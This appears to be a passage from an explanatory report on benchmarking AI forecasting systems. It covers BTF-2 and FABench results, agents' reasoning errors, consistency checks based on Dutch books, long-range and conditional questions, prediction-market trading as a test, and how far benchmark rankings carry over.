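Researchers can separate the two skills in a backtest by running the same questions twice, once with the agent's own searches and once with evidence someone else has collected. Liptay and colleagues did this on BTF-2 with four models from early 2026. In the second experiment, the models couldn't search and all worked from the research summaries that Bosse and colleagues prepared. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

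| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus scored 0.012 better than Gemini when each model did its own research, but 0.012 worse when both had the same evidence. Opus therefore seems to be better at finding evidence, and Gemini at forecasting from it. Choosing Opus for its leaderboard position would have been a mistake for anyone who planned to give the model a ready-made briefing.

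The separation isn't complete, because an agent uses judgment whenever it decides what to search for next. The instructions also mattered as much as the model. A longer prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score on the summaries from 0.141 to 0.129, but made no difference to Opus's score when Opus did its own research.

One BTF-2 question shows how either weakness can lead to similarly bad forecasts. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The house had repeatedly scheduled the vote without holding it, but the government had a strong reason to get the bill through because Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit. The house approved the bill on 29 October. In one run, Opus made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, never connected the bill with the summit, and forecast 30%. In another, it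 made the connection but still forecast only 35%. Liptay and colleagues' own, more accurate system forecast 70%.

Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found a serious reasoning error in only 24. Many of these errors concerned what political and business leaders had reason to do, or whether they would carry out their stated plans. The experts didn't review Opus's accurate forecasts, so they would have missed cases where it was right for a bad reason.

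FABench scores also depend a lot on how much research a model does. Wang and colleagues found that a model's gain from search had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of pages it read, but only 0.24 with its accuracy without search.

### Where FABench's agents went wrong

Wang and colleagues also averaged the eight models' Brier scores on each question and compared the result with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. On 76 of the 287 questions, the average was worse than 0.25 both with and without search, and on 28 of those, no model beat 0.25. Search moved the average from worse than 0.25 to better on another 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11.

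A yes/no forecast scores worse than 0.25 whenever it falls on the wrong side of 50%, which often happens even to good forecasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 70% or 30% will be on the wrong side 30% of the time. With search, the models scored worse than 0.25 on 87 questions, which is also 30%, so the count alone can't show that they reasoned badly.

The records of what the agents read and wrote provide better evidence, though Wang and colleagues traced only eight questions. Search helped when the decisive facts were already public. Without search, the models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave interest rates unchanged in July 2026. After finding reports of a split vote and rising inflation, none of them gave more than a 30% chance, and the bank raised rates.

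In one of the failures, agents relied on an unofficial report over a newer official statement. The question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight, Gaganyaan G1, by 15 September, which it did not. Using only the news archive, no model gave a probability above 40%. With web search, four models raised their forecasts to between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window relayed on social media, although the head of the programme had since said that the flight would be at the end of the year or later.

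In another case, the agents followed a mistaken public consensus. They gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than anybody had publicly forecast. A forecast of 72% was reasonable on that evidence, but 99% allowed almost no chance that the film industry was wrong.

In the remaining error, the agents applied correct evidence to the wrong case. The question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The agents found that a planned gold coin would take many months to produce, and assumed the same of every Trump coin. The Mint then released a $1 coin on a faster schedule that it hadn't announced.

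Eight questions are too few to show how common each error is. The space launch question is also not typical of the 11 questions that search spoiled, seven of which concern finance.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

A consistency check tests whether a model's probabilities on related questions contradict each other. Researchers can run it on the day of the forecast because it doesn't depend on how the events turn out.

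Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because every win by five points is also a win by one. If the model had to trade at these probabilities, somebody could buy a $1 ticket on the smaller margin from it for 40 cents and sell it a $1 ticket on the larger margin for 50 cents, making 10 cents. If the candidate wins by five points or more, the two tickets cancel out. If the margin is at least one point but less than five, the bettor collects another dollar. Otherwise neither ticket pays. A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

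Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the size of the guaranteed profit. They generated sets of related questions, asked models each question separately, and applied ten kinds of check. The conditional check, for example, tests whether the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second if the first happens.

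They then compared inconsistency with Brier scores on resolved questions. For the conditional check, the correlation across forecasters was 0.92 on questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 0.71 on questions written from news. For all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, respectively.

The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40 for individual checks, so it is probably partly due to luck. The simplest check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions. The study covered few forecasters, all from 2024. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if consistency did nothing to improve accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes at least three of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues adjusted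 a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this didn't reliably make them more accurate.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found a similar relationship with more models. The study asked 15 models for the chances that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Consistency separated the models much more clearly, with significant differences in 101 of the 105 pairs, compared with 32 for the Brier score.

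A model's consistency depends heavily on how researchers word the prompt, and irrelevant details could make a model ten times less consistent. A consistent forecaster can still be very inaccurate, like someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

It is easy to make forecasts consistent, but harder to make them more accurate at the same time. In the election example, the obvious fix is to change both forecasts to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse, although the total squared error still falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

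In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported a method for revising forecasts that uses the reasoning behind them as well as the probabilities. A language model generates several questions related to the original, such as its opposite, and the forecasting system answers them all. A small model trained for this then uses all the answers and their reasoning to revise each probability. On ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

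In Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, making forecasts consistent did little by itself to improve accuracy. A purely mathematical repair removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without the special training also removed every contradiction, but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. When they withheld the reasoning from their own method, its gain fell to 2.7%. Most of the method's benefit seems to come from evidence the system found while answering one question and could use on another. Some of it may come just from making more attempts, since averaging ten runs of the original system improved the score by 6.6%.

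### Questions that benchmarks hardly test

Few benchmark scores measure long-range forecasting ability. The median deadline in FABench is 62 days away, BTF-2 covers less than three months, and ForecastBench's ten-year questions won't resolve for years. Predicting that little will change often works well over two months but poorly over ten years, so skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. To provide some evidence sooner, Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 consistency checks from questions that resolve by or in 2028. These checks can show that a model's forecasts about 2028 contradict each other, but they can't detect errors in forecasts that are consistent.

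Forecasts of very rare events are even harder to test. Suppose a benchmark has 300 independent questions about disasters, each with a true chance of one in a thousand. There is a 74% chance that none of them happens. If none does, a forecaster who said one in a million would score slightly better than one who gave the correct probability. An average score also ignores how much is at stake, so missing a pandemic counts no more than missing a by-election. Taleb and Tetlock saw the same weakness in yes/no questions.

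Conditional questions are about what will happen if something else does, such as how crime will change if a city cuts its police budget. Alexander considers them more useful than ordinary questions because they bear directly on policy, and several forecasting companies already offer them. Alexander discussed the remaining problems with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2026. The institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on these questions and expect it to improve gradually. The institute is working on a benchmark that should measure this better within months.

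In an early result from the consistency study, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the conditional rule by more than the allowed margin on 41% of the question sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those from news. Consistency checks are especially useful for conditional questions because ordinary scoring can grade a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores.

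Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the causal question people care about. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would make a bad economy in 2027 more likely. A bad economy in 2026 could help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027, so a bad economy could be more likely after a Democratic victory even if the victory does no harm. No real event can settle the causal question, because nobody can rerun the election with the other result. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This will help only if AI systems find causal questions harder than ordinary ones by a similar amount in the game and in the real world.

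All these benchmarks also give the forecaster the question. FABench's software finds events automatically, but it searches release calendars, news and prediction markets and keeps events that many people already follow. To test whether a system can notice what others have missed, a benchmark would have to score the questions the system proposes, perhaps by how much they turned out to matter, and none of the main benchmarks does this.

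### Trading profit as a test

Paleka and colleagues, in their paper on pitfalls, recommend live trading for profit on prediction markets as the final test of a forecasting system. Copying the market price earns nothing, so a system can make money consistently only if it has information that the price doesn't reflect or acts on information sooner than other traders.

A more accurate forecaster can still make less money, because profit depends on being on the right side of the market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper that introduced Prophet Arena, gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But the first thinks the price is too high, bets against the event, and loses an average of 10 cents per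 share. The second bets on the event and gains an average of 10 cents per share, even though its forecast is much too high.

An accurate forecaster may also have too small an advantage over the market to profit from trading. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that the possible advantage over a busy market is about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. In a backtest on ForecastBench's market questions, the system built by Alur and colleagues scored 0.075 when it could see the market price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. That suggests a real advantage, but the backtest didn't require anyone to trade on the forecasts. A forecaster who knows that an event has a 52% probability can't expect to profit by buying if the quoted price is 50 cents but the lowest offer is 53.

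Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that forecasts as well as the market may already outperform most participants, citing a study by Akey and colleagues in which roughly 69% of Polymarket users lost money. The model would do so mainly by avoiding losses, since a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade.

The most striking reports of profit are anecdotes. Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that one founder of a forecasting company claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and that another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. To match the first gain by luck, a gambler staking everything on even bets would need about 16 wins in a row, a chance of one in 65,000. Luck is unlikely to produce such a gain for any particular trader, but a popular market has many traders, and those who lose their money don't publicize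 it.

A long record of profit after costs, on many unrelated events, would be very good evidence of forecasting skill, but a lack of profit is much weaker evidence against it. Trading also covers only subjects that people bet on, so it provides no evidence about skill on the neglected kinds of question.

### How far scores carry over

Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general. They compare this with ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures with unusually many dog breeds. Despite this skew, models trained on ImageNet learned visual features that were useful elsewhere, but nobody has shown the same for forecasting questions.

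Scores vary by subject. On FABench, models with search averaged 63.2 on the Brier Index for health questions but 49.1 for culture and 49.8 for weather, both slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Some of the difference could be chance, since there are only 16 culture questions and 13 weather questions.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared human forecasts with 18 months of developments in AI. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. According to Alexander, the best AI forecasters have made the same mistake. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. Alexander notes that some experts don't think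 these misses show a special weakness. But a forecaster who does well by expecting slow change is likely to do badly in a field that changes quickly.

Live benchmarks are harder and more trustworthy than most AI tests because their questions cover many subjects and nobody knows the answers yet. ForecastBench and Metaculus use different questions, scoring rules and human experts, but the best systems scored close to the experts on both in summer 2026. Learning ForecastBench's templates alone would not have produced the progress seen on Metaculus.

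It is less clear whether the benchmarks also rank systems in the same order, and nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison. One encouraging case is Cassi, the top AI system on ForecastBench. It was fourth in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, according to the leaderboard de Neufville reproduced. Wang and colleagues also tested GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B on two sets of questions, from March and July 2026. GLM did better on both, with and without the news archive, but never by much more than a point on the Brier Index.

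Rankings can also differ. In October 2025, different OpenAI models led the two halves of ForecastBench, and on BTF-2 Opus and Gemini swapped ranks on the same questions when the evidence changed. Benchmarks probably separate strong systems from weak ones consistently, but don't rank close rivals consistently. A company choosing between two leading systems would learn more by testing both on the kinds of question it needs answered.
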